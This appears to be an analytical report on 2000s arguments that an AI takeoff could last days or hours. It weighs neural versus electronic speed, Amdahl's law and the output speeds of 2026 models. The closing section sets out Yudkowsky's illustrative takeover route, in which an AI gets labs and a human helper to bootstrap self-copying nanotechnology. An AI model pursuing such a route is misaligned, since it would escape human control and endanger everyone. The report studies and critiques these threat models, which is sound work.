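# Arguments for an AI takeoff lasting days or hours in 2000s writing on AI risk

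## The claim and what would support it

An AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to ability far beyond any person's. In the 2000s, a few writers on AI risk thought this rise might take only days, or even hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued for the idea over about a decade. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put it forward in one well-known passage. They and others argued that a takeoff could be this fast because transistors switch faster than neurons fire, computers stand idle, programs are easy to copy, a machine could absorb the internet, and an AI that can program could rewrite its own code.

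In this report, a hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or hours, too fast for people to respond. A soft takeoff is the same rise over years or decades. Usage varies, and the LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, from an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, also counts a rise over several months as hard. The newer LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines the process as ending only once the AI could control the fate of civilization, which is well beyond exceeding human intelligence.

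### From Good to the debate of 2008

The idea of a runaway goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the repetition is implicit, with each machine designing a successor that is better at design. Good's famous passage does not give a duration for this process.

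*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium, mentions durations, but the shortest comes from fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, noted that the novelist Greg Bear had pictured the major changes happening within hours. (Bear's story, *Blood Music*, is about engineered cells and has no AI takeoff in it.) Vinge himself asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman intelligence woke up, a range so wide that it is hardly an estimate. He replied that he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind.

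Yudkowsky turned the idea of a runaway increase in machine intelligence into an engineering plan, in a series of documents that began in 1998 with *Coding a Transhuman AI*. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than people and surpasses them through recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly redesigns itself and uses each gain in intelligence to make the next. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005, but Yudkowsky presented these as deadlines for getting ahead of weapons based on nanotechnology and said they were not the most likely dates.

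The explicit definition came two years later, in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff there as a transition to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence over the course of days or hours", but a table near the front of the same document instead gives "weeks or hours". Within a few pages, he also went from calling a very quick rise past human level possible to calling an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely scenario.

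Bostrom was more guarded in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and listed ways it would differ from other technologies, including that it might emerge suddenly. He wrote that the transition from roughly human-level AI to full-blown superintelligence "may be very rapid, perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He hedged this claim with both "may" and "perhaps", and had already described the paper as a cartoonish sketch of a few ideas. He attributed the general hypothesis to Vinge and to a 1998 discussion of Vinge's work, so he was partly reporting an idea already in circulation.

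Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the case is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He wrote there that an AI might increase in intelligence extremely fast, and named recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason to suspect it. In late 2008 he debated the point with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog, and the posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He informally called a fast rise in capability within a single AI project "FOOM".

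| Writer | Starting level | End level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any person | Human intelligence left far behind | None given |
| Vinge, 1993 | The first greater-than-human intelligence | A "Post-Human era" | A month or two, or a day or two |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Prehuman or human-equivalent AI | Strong transhumanity or superintelligence | Days or hours; elsewhere weeks or hours |
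| Bostrom, 2003 | Roughly human-level AI | Superintelligence with revolutionary applications | Perhaps days rather than years |
| Yudkowsky, debating Hanson, 2008 | Some unspecified point in AI development | An AI that quickly delivers decades' worth of human technology | Weeks or hours |

These five estimates are of different quantities. Good's explosion begins above human level, roughly where Bostrom's transition is already well under way. In Yudkowsky's glossary, takeoff can start below human level, so the AI has further to go and the claim that it takes only days is stronger.

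### The AI they knew, and those who favored a slower course

None of these writers had seen anything like a modern language model. The AI they knew was largely hand-written code and rules. Yudkowsky most admired Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb that could modify one another. In 1999 Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI or of any AI, although he knew it only through Lenat's papers and descriptions and never found the source code. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge in logical form. In the 2008 debate Hanson praised Cyc's size and scope, but thought it had captured so little of what people know that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. Yudkowsky replied that he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon.

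Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to require a great deal of original, brilliant coding because he thought the field lacked the right design. If he was right, a long period in which little works could end abruptly when somebody finds the design and runs it on existing machines.

Others at the time expected a slower takeoff, or at least hoped for one. Vinge thought it very likely that raising human intelligence through networks and better interfaces would be an easier way to reach superhuman ability than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". According to the LessWrong Wiki, Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all considered a soft takeoff preferable, as both safer and easier to engineer. But preferring a soft takeoff doesn't mean predicting one, and Vinge also talked of a takeoff lasting a day or two.

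In a 2010 post reprinted with the debate, Hanson based a forecast on a comparison between minds and cities. Nobody expects a theorist to discover a deep principle of cities and use it to build one vastly better than New York, because cities work by getting many details right and their parts depend on one another. Hanson argued that minds are similar and so "best improve gradually". According to Yudkowsky, though, Hanson objected mainly to the idea that the rise would be local, with one project pulling away from everybody else, while most other critics objected to its speed.

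### Five claims that often travel together

The claim at issue here is that AI's jump past human ability will take days. Much of the confusion about takeoff comes from merging this claim with four others: that superhuman AI is possible, that it will come soon, that it will come without warning, and that the jump will be large. A person can accept all four and still reject the claim about days.

The easiest questions to set aside are whether a takeoff will happen and when, since neither bears on how long it would last. Vinge reported a minority view that the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, in which case there might never be a runaway. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date,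 but that isn't evidence about how long an intelligence explosion would last once it started. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence might take quite a while to arrive, but that the final stage could still be swift.

Warning is harder to separate from speed, since a sudden event sounds like an unexpected one. Vinge did expect a surprise, perhaps even for the researchers, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". But in *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky placed the real FOOM at the point where an AI can do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. A commenter pointed out that waiting for an AI that good might give people "years or decades of warning". A takeoff lasting days could therefore follow decades of visible progress. Another commenter thought that even a six-month takeoff could leave people unable to react, because the AI might stay hidden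 until it was ready to act.

Human evolution produced a large jump in ability, but it did so slowly. Brains in the human line grew about fivefold over some five million years, according to *Hard Takeoff*, and abilities increased enormously. Yudkowsky used the comparison to suggest that small changes in design can have great effects. Even if he was right, that doesn't establish how long an AI takeoff would take.

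### A start, an end and a rate

An argument that takeoff lasts days must specify the levels of capability at which takeoff starts and ends, and the rate of progress between them. Suppose the end level is about a thousand times the starting level on some scale. Reaching it takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). For takeoff to last three days, the AI must double its capability every 7.2 hours on average.

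Given that figure, if each doubling takes ten successive cycles of finding, building and testing an improvement, each cycle can last no more than about 43 minutes. An argument for a takeoff lasting days therefore has to give a reason to expect cycles roughly that short, and "AI would improve quickly" is much too weak a claim to do so. The scale used here is also only a convenience, because the debate had no agreed unit of intelligence, and a thousandfold gain in one measure may be a modest gain in another.

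The doublings need not be equally long, and if they get shorter, the length of the takeoff can depend heavily on the starting level. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take almost exactly a year, with about 354 days for the first five and only 11 for the last five. The same events can therefore be correctly described as a takeoff of a year, measured from human level, or of a week and a half, measured from 32 times human level, which is closer to where Good began. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay, similarly summarizes Yudkowsky's view as being that the process could take a few hours or a few years, "depending on what point you measured from".

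A growth equation alone does not give the missing rate. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky illustrated self-improvement with the equation for compound interest, dy/dt = m·y, where y is the level reached and m is how strongly that level feeds back into growth. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by m. If m is 0.096 per hour, capability doubles every 7.2 hours and the thousandfold rise takes three days. If m is 0.69 per year, the same rise takes ten years, which is a soft takeoff. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked, "Why not estimate m?"

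Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics would predict the trajectory of a takeoff quantitatively, because real development would be full of jumps and bottlenecks, so he made only qualitative predictions. A commenter objected that someone who cannot predict the trajectory cannot say a takeoff would last an hour or a day and rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can be ignorant of the exact path and still judge that it is unlikely to pass through a narrow gap, and he regarded the human timescale as such a gap. This distinction is fair in principle, but the argument then depends on the gap being narrow. Even if it is, the argument excludes only the middle of the range of possible durations and does not show that a takeoff would last days.

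Bostrom's passage has a similar gap. The reason he gave there was that getting from the AI of 2003 to human level appears much harder than getting from human level to superintelligence, but he didn't say how much harder. If the first stage takes 50 years, a second stage that is ten times easier would take five years, and one that is a hundred times easier would take six months. For the second stage to take three days, it would have to be about 6,000 times shorter than the first. Any support for a takeoff lasting days would have to come from considerations like better hardware, self-modified source code and easy copying, which Bostrom mentioned elsewhere in the same list.

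### Three verdicts

The reasons for extreme speed differ in how much they take for granted, and three verdicts mark the difference.

A reason is independent if its premises can be supported without first accepting that takeoff would be fast. For example, a laboratory might time an AI through several rounds of improving its own design and find that its capability doubled every seven hours. A skeptic could check those measurements without assuming a fast takeoff, but could still doubt that the trend would continue.

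A reason to expect a fast takeoff is conditional if it supports that conclusion only when some other claim is true. For example, a warehouse full of idle computers would speed up an AI only if the AI could make good use of more computing power. Such a reason may be strong when its condition holds, but an argument that relies on it also needs to show that the condition does hold, and early enough in the takeoff to matter.

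The remaining verdict is that a reason is circular. Someone might argue that an AI would become superintelligent within days because a superintelligence could redesign itself in an afternoon. Perhaps it could, but an afternoon is plausible only if the AI already has the abilities whose arrival time is in question. This mistake is easy to miss when a writer is vague about how capable the AI is at the start, because the writer can call it "human-level" in one sentence and give it superhuman design abilities in the next.

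### Assuming speed to be safe

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence could jump by arbitrarily large amounts. The assumption was conservative, it discouraged people from planning to build AI they did not understand, and he thought large jumps were probable in the real world. The first two reasons are about the effects of making the assumption rather than the speed of a takeoff, so they would be just as good if large jumps were very unlikely.

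Yudkowsky had explained this sense of "conservative" in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both are sensible, but their figures differ by a factor of twenty, so neither can be taken as a forecast. Yudkowsky listed a hard takeoff as the engineer's kind of assumption. He was willing to plan for things he did not expect. He thought the first AIs would run on conventional multiprocessor machines, but still considered it fair to demand a safety method that would work on irregular hardware prone to radiation errors.

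He also compared the stakes. An AI that controls traffic is responsible for the lives of a few million people, while a superhuman AI could affect billions. Counting lives alone, a 0.1% chance of the superhuman AI deserves as much weight as the certainty of the traffic controller, since 0.1% of four billion is four million. The calculation shows why a small probability can deserve a large effort, but it assumes the 0.1% figure and provides no evidence for it.

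The cautious assumption has limits even as advice on planning. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* imagined a strategy that would give a 1% chance of surviving a danger that is 90% likely, but would make deadly a 10%-likely danger that people would otherwise survive. Such a strategy adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival and subtracts 10. Preparing for the worst case is prudent only if the preparation does not ruin the other cases. Yudkowsky accepted something close to this in the chapter, writing that a strategy must not fail catastrophically if a sharp jump never comes.

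That leaves his separate judgment that large jumps are probable, which is a claim about the world. It concerns only the size of a jump, so a very large jump spread over five years would satisfy it. To conclude that takeoff would last days or hours, he also needed a mechanism that determines how fast the jump happens.

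## Electronic speed and neural speed

The simplest proposed mechanism was that electronics runs much faster than neurons, which signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky put the rate at 100 spikes a second "on a good day" and compared it with a 2 GHz processor, which ticks two billion times a second. If an AI could think faster than a person by the same ratio, it could get through decades of thinking in about a minute.

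### How the million-fold figure arises

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known version, with a million-fold speedup, in his chapter on AI and global risk. He compared the brain with physical limits rather than with any existing computer. He wrote that the fastest observed neurons fire 1,000 times a second, although he gave 200 times a second as the brain's characteristic speed. The fastest axons, the fibers that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 150 meters a second. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules), while the thermodynamic minimum for an ordinary computing step at room temperature is about 0.003 attojoules per bit.

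The table sets these figures beside the 2 GHz chip from *Hard Takeoff*.

| Quantity | Brain | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per second, ordinary neuron | 100 to 200 | 2 billion (2 GHz chip) | 10 to 20 million |
| Events per second, fastest neurons | 1,000 | 2 billion (2 GHz chip) | 2 million |
| Signal speed | 150 m/s | 300 million m/s (light) | 2 million |
| Energy per operation | 15,000 attojoules | 0.003 attojoules (physical minimum) | 5 million |

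Every ratio is above a million. Yudkowsky concluded that the laws of physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than ours without shrinking it, cooling it or using quantum computing. Signal speed and energy use matter as much as firing rate. At 150 meters a second, a signal takes about two-thirds of a millisecond to cross ten centimeters of brain, however fast the parts at either end can switch. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a million-fold speedup at the same energy per operation would take 20 megawatts.

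A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a mind sped up a million times would live through a subjective year about every 31 seconds. Yudkowsky calculates that a millennium would take about eight and a half hours, though without rounding it is closer to 8.8.

The biological numbers are reasonable. The Conversation's *It feels instantaneous but how long does it really take to think* gives 70 to 120 meters a second for thick, insulated fibers and only 0.5 to 2 for the thin fibers that carry pain, so a figure of 150 overstates the brain's speed. The electronic numbers are weaker. Signals in real chips travel well below the speed of light, and real chips use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Chips with the quoted clock speed already existed in 2008, but the comparisons of signal speed and energy use are with hardware that might one day be built.

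*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more cautious version of the argument. Even if 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, were needed to do the work of a single neural spike, transistors switching a billion times a second would still be 10,000 times faster than neurons firing 100 times a second. The supplement presents this as a point about what is possible in principle, not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take.

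### What the argument assumes

Getting from these ratios to a takeoff lasting days takes four premises:

1. A physical system could think as people do, only much faster.
2. Software could turn the speed of electronics into speed of thought.
3. The first AI able to do AI research would actually run that fast.
4. Faster thinking would speed up AI research in proportion.

Suppose that all four are true, and that human researchers would need 50 years to get from human-level AI to something vastly superhuman. An AI thinking 10,000 times as fast would do the work in under two days, and one thinking a million times as fast would need 26 minutes. (The 50 years is made up. Nobody knew the real figure, and the answer scales directly with it.)

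The physical premise is close to established, because the measurements are sound and no known law limits thinking to the speed of neurons. The other three premises were guesses in 2008. Yudkowsky acknowledged this about the software claim, which he introduced with "I suspect".

### The hundred-step rule

Yudkowsky based that suspicion mainly on a rule of thumb from neuroscience, which he later credited, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), to a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. If neurons fire about 100 times a second, then anything a person does in a second can involve at most about 100 steps that must happen one after another, although billions of neurons may be active at each step.

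*Brain limits* derives the same number differently. People recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. If steps are counted by firing rate instead, only ten fit into 100 milliseconds. The rule therefore doesn't define a step precisely, but on either count human thought involves few sequential steps.

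A computer can run far longer chains of successive events than people can. Yudkowsky calculated that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. A 2013 processor could perform about 10^14 successive events in a day. He conceded that a processor event, such as multiplying two numbers, is rather simple. But he thought long chains were valuable because discoveries build on one another, and nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity.

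In 2008 he went further, suspecting that the brain's massive parallelism is "mostly cache lookups". A cache stores earlier answers so that a program can fetch them instead of computing them again. On this view, the brain is so slow that it has to keep a vast number of ready-made answers and search them all at once, whereas a fast machine could work the answers out. A correctly designed midsize computer cluster might then think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain.

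His supporting point was that any machine running at 200 Hz would need absurd amounts of parallelism to do anything in real time. That is true, but the argument also requires that fast parts would make most of the parallel work unnecessary, which doesn't follow.

### A clock rate is not a rate of thought

The hundred-step rule limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence, but not how many operations it can carry out in each step. With about 100 trillion synapses and 100 steps a second, the brain may carry out around 10^16 operations a second. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16.

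If thinking requires all 10^16 operations per second, a 2 GHz processor that does one operation per tick would need five million seconds, or about 58 days, to reproduce one second of human thought. It would be five million times slower than a brain, even though it is 20 million times faster than a neuron. Which of these numbers matters depends on how much of the brain's work is dispensable, which nobody knew in 2008.

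One reader of *Hard Takeoff* called the cache theory "just patently false" and compared the brain instead to a graphics chip, which does thousands of calculations at once. The reader also asked what it would mean to run a brain at 2 GHz. The 2025 supplement partly answers this by describing a hypothetical device with hundreds of transistors for each neuron, which could run at transistor speed. But 100 billion neurons would require tens of trillions of transistors, not counting those for the connections, and the device would need special-purpose wiring. An ordinary computer reuses the same circuits for different parts of a calculation, so it has to do those parts one after another.

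In chess, a large advantage in raw speed produced much less ability than its size would suggest. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that world champion Garry Kasparov played competitively against IBM's Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second. He put Deep Blue at two billion moves a second, ten times the usual figure of 200 million, but even at the usual figure the machine examined positions 100 million times as fast as Kasparov. With that advantage, it won a close match in 1997. Kasparov got far more out of each position, which is a matter of software rather than speed.

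### How fast would the first one be?

Total computing power also bears on the premise about the first capable AI. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), an earlier Bostrom paper, estimated the brain's processing power and forecast when computers would match it. Such forecasts are hard to reconcile with a million-fold speedup. If human-level AI arrives just as hardware matches the brain, and its software is about as efficient as the brain's, the first such AI will think at about human speed.

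In 1993, Vinge allowed that somebody might build a human equivalent on weaker hardware if they accepted an artificial being that was "literally slow", but he called this far-fetched. He expected the software to take so much trial and error that hardware would be substantially more powerful than the brain by the time it worked. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in 2008 that hardware would be far ahead of AI theory, so finding the right design would suddenly make available speed that the hardware already had.

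This forecast is coherent, but it assumes that software will be the last component developed. By 2013 Yudkowsky was less sure. He said he was generally uncertain about a scenario in which a large organization runs its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start and ends up with an AI slower than a person overall, but he could not call it implausible. He countered that a slow AI on a great deal of hardware probably has poor algorithms, and so has more to gain from better ones.

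### Does faster thinking mean faster research?

The three-day takeoff described earlier, with ten doublings and ten cycles of improvement per doubling, leaves about 43 minutes for each cycle. If human researchers need a month for one cycle, and spend the whole month thinking, an AI has to think only 1,000 times as fast as they do to finish a cycle in that time, which is far less than a million-fold speedup.

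But suppose that a tenth of the month goes on something that does not get faster, such as a training run on a fixed set of machines. Then each cycle takes at least three days, even if thinking takes no time, and 100 cycles take at least 300 days. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up everything else. *Why AI may not foom*, a skeptical post on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the parts of an AI. It argues that upgrading one module does little for the whole system, and that if even a few parts are hard to improve, making the AI think faster becomes difficult.

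Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that theoretical mathematics is limited only by the speed of thought, while astronomy is limited by the supply of telescopes. AI research is somewhere between them. It needs less apparatus than astronomy, but researchers have to run programs as well as think about them, and waiting for experiments and deliveries would slow the work further. The premise that research speeds up in strict proportion to thought is therefore the one most likely to be false, although a partial speedup could still be very large.

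### A fast dog is still a dog

Vinge raised a different difficulty, which would remain even if research required only thought. He called a mind that is merely a sped-up human "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity would have to be more than that. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed," he wrote, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

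Hutter made the same point by noting that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2013 that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and that the species with the fastest neurons does not dominate the planet.

The example of a sped-up dog is a good argument against treating speed as intelligence, but a weaker one against speed as a route to intelligence, because people, unlike dogs, have done AI research. If people of ordinary ability would reach superintelligence after 50 years of work, a faster mind of the same ability would reach it sooner. The objection succeeds only if some necessary step is as far beyond human researchers as calculus is beyond a dog. Nobody has shown whether such a step exists.

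Speed and quality also overlap. Vinge attributed human superiority over evolution partly to speed, since people can run "what if" scenarios in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Hutter pointed out that a faster agent has more time to reflect between observations, which should improve its decisions, though limited information may restrict what any agent can do. He concluded that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

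### Speed explosion and intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without necessarily getting smarter. He credited the argument for a speed explosion to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quoted Yudkowsky's short version from 1996.

In this argument, computing speed doubles every two years while humans design the chips. Once human-level AIs take over the design work, it doubles every two years of *their* time. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so the speed would become infinite after four years if there were no physical limits.

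Chalmers held that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they would work well together. In his example, a machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

This argument's own figures don't support a very sudden takeoff, although people often cite it as a case for one. The first ten doublings take up all but about a day and a half of the four years. The takeoff lasts days only if one starts counting near the end, when the AIs already think a thousand times as fast as people. Chalmers's conservative estimate for getting from AI just above human level to superintelligence was "within decades". He thought "within years" was not unreasonable, and noted that some would suggest days.

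Hutter agreed that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He observed that if an AI and its whole environment speed up together, the AI behaves as before, only faster.

Yudkowsky later gave up this version of the argument. In 2013 he wrote that hardware speed probably would not be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion, contrary to what he had thought sixteen years earlier. One of his reasons was that serial speed had hardly increased since 2004, even with new chip factories. He still expected some sort of "incredibly fast thinking" eventually, but found it hard to guess at what stage of an AI's growth it would arrive.

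### How fast the models of 2026 are

The output speed of language models is a first measurement of how fast a capable AI runs. These models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, produces 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times that speed. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese model from the same year.

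*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) uses a human typing rate of 120 words a minute.

| Writer | Words per minute | Multiple of a fast typist |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typist | 120 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | about 2,400 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | about 3,500 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 5,900 | 50 |

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* puts human performance at about 10 bits a second across very different tasks, some of which need little movement. In one record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the player looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Picking out one arrangement from all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, so the player absorbed roughly 12 bits a second. Markus Meister, who co-wrote the paper, argues in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the limit applies even to pure thought. This is debatable, because nobody can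 directly count the bits in a silent thought. If Meister is right, comparing the models with a typist is roughly fair, even though thought might seem much faster than typing.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists minutes per task separately from output speed. Much of the difference between the time to finish a task and the time to write the answer comes from reasoning that a model writes out first. For example, a 1,000-word memo might take a person an eight-hour day. Claude Opus 5 could write the words in about 25 seconds, over 1,000 times as fast. If it first wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it would take nearly seven minutes, which is about 70 times as fast as the person. A model can also work around the clock, which multiplies its advantage over a person working a 40-hour week by another factor of about four.

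These multiples are large and vary widely with the task, but they are far below a million. At 20 to 50 times human speed, a three-day takeoff allows only 60 to 150 days' worth of human-speed thinking.

The gap exists for the reason skeptics gave in 2008. A chip running at 2 GHz goes through about 26 million clock cycles in the time DeepSeek's model takes to produce one token. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for every token, and each takes about two arithmetic operations, so a single token takes roughly 100 billion operations. At 50 to 80 tokens a second, these models take successive steps more slowly than an active neuron fires, although each step involves far more work than a spike. Their designers built capable AI using the kind of massive parallelism that Yudkowsky suspected was mostly a workaround.

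The speeds are partly a commercial choice, since companies serve many customers from the same chips and could give one user more speed at a higher price. Special hardware could also increase them. Both models let users choose how much reasoning to do before answering, which would be of little use if more reasoning never improved the answers. We can't infer from this evidence how fast a differently designed AI could think, so Yudkowsky's claim about a "correctly designed" system is still open. The evidence counts only against the forecast that the first capable systems would be built that way.

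### The physical limit and the forecast

Electronic speed is an independent reason to believe that minds much faster than ours are possible. A skeptic can check the spike rates, signal speeds and energy use without taking any view on takeoff. But it is a reason to expect a takeoff lasting days only if an AI already does research about as well as people, thinks perhaps a thousand times as fast and seldom has to wait for anything.

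The forecast about the first systems has done worse. If the first AI able to take over AI research resembles the models of 2026, the million-fold figure is too high by a factor of 20,000 or more, and the cautious 10,000-fold figure by a factor of at least 200. Such an AI might later redesign itself to run much faster, and in 2013 Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that better algorithms or more hardware would bring a huge gain in effective speed. But that speed would be a result of self-improvement, so it could not explain why the self-improvement that produced it was quick.

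## From fast thinking to fast change in the physical world

An AI could become far more intelligent than any person without moving any objects, if the work needed only computers that were already running. But under the newer LessWrong definition, takeoff ends only when an AI could control the fate of civilization, and for that it would also need machines, materials or people to act for it. Most of these work at ordinary speeds. A factory takes months or years to build, and a cell culture grows at the same rate however fast the AI thinks. To a mind running a million times as fast as ours, an overnight delivery would seem to take about 2,700 years. Better computers also have to be manufactured, so the same delays could slow the growth of intelligence itself.

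### How waiting limits a speedup

Amdahl's law puts a number on the problem. Suppose that a share *s* of a project, measured by the time it takes people, cannot go any faster, while everything else goes *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

As *k* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but *s* stays constant, so the total speedup cannot exceed 1/*s*.

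| Speedup of everything else (*k*) | Total speedup if *s* is 10% | Total speedup if *s* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 10 | just under 100 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, a mind a million times as fast as a person finishes only slightly sooner than one a thousand times as fast. A project that would take people 50 years still takes at least five years if *s* is 10%, and at least six months if *s* is 1%. Finishing it in a week would require *s* to be below about 0.04%, or one week of unavoidable waiting in 50 years.

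Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way about Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory invented the computer mouse and who hoped to use better computer tools to build still better ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint a post in which Yudkowsky pointed out that a group producing only 1% of the progress it uses gains very little from its own improvements, since becoming 50% more productive adds only about half a percent to its overall progress.

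However, the formula applies to a fixed list of tasks. People run experiments partly because an experiment takes less time than a century of thought. A mind that could do that thinking almost instantly might choose different tasks that involve much less waiting. The formula allows for this possibility, and Yudkowsky's reply to the objection depends on it.

### A week to fast tools

Yudkowsky replied in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that it was a failure of imagination to say a fast mind could affect the world only as fast as human hands could work for it. Molecules interact in femtoseconds (10^-15 seconds each), and in 1992 the engineer K. Eric Drexler had described molecular manipulators that would carry out more than a million mechanical operations a second.

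Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a human civilization locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved at microns per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He thought the obvious candidate was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Such machines would work quickly, and they could build copies of themselves because atoms are a ready supply of identical parts.

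In his illustration, the AI learns enough about how proteins fold to design working ones. It gets commercial laboratories and a human helper to carry out the first physical steps, then uses the resulting crude molecular machinery to build successively better machinery. He wrote that this might "imaginably" take on the order of a week, after which events would proceed at the AI's pace.

He introduced the scenario by warning that each added detail makes a story less probable, although people often find the detailed version more convincing. He called the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and said that there might be better routes, but that he did not know them because he was "not that smart". He argued more generally that a capable mind that found one path blocked would look for another. The week is therefore an example of a short route rather than a forecast.

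### What the week assumes

This scenario requires the AI to do nearly all of the science by thinking. At a million-fold speedup, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Even that may not be enough if the existing data fit several answers and only a new measurement can show which is correct. Simulations are most trustworthy for the kinds of molecules that people have already measured, and the first molecular factory would be unlike any of those.

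The AI's first attempts also have to succeed. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories of the time advertised a 72-hour turnaround, which would allow two successive orders in a week. Each order could include many designs, but the AI could use only the first order's results to improve the second. If it needed 20 rounds, the laboratory work alone would take two months.

Yudkowsky had noticed a related weakness in Drexler's work. In *Total Nano Domination*, a November 2008 post, he wrote that, as far as he could see, Drexler made properly cautious assumptions about everything except debugging. There, Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. Real faults are often hidden, and finding them takes repeated tests.

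Living cells are some evidence that Drexler's machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points to kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo around inside cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. It also describes algae as solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. These examples show that molecular machines can exist and reproduce, but kinesin is some 5,000 times slower than the manipulators Drexler described. Algae need hours to double even though their molecules interact in femtoseconds, so a factory made of fast parts can still be slow. If artificial machines doubled once a day, one gram of them would take 20 days to become a tonne.

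Other designs might spread much faster. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some self-copying machines could cover the Earth in two days. But he added that to take over the world, the machines' owner would also need weapons or some other means of governing, and would have to design all of it.

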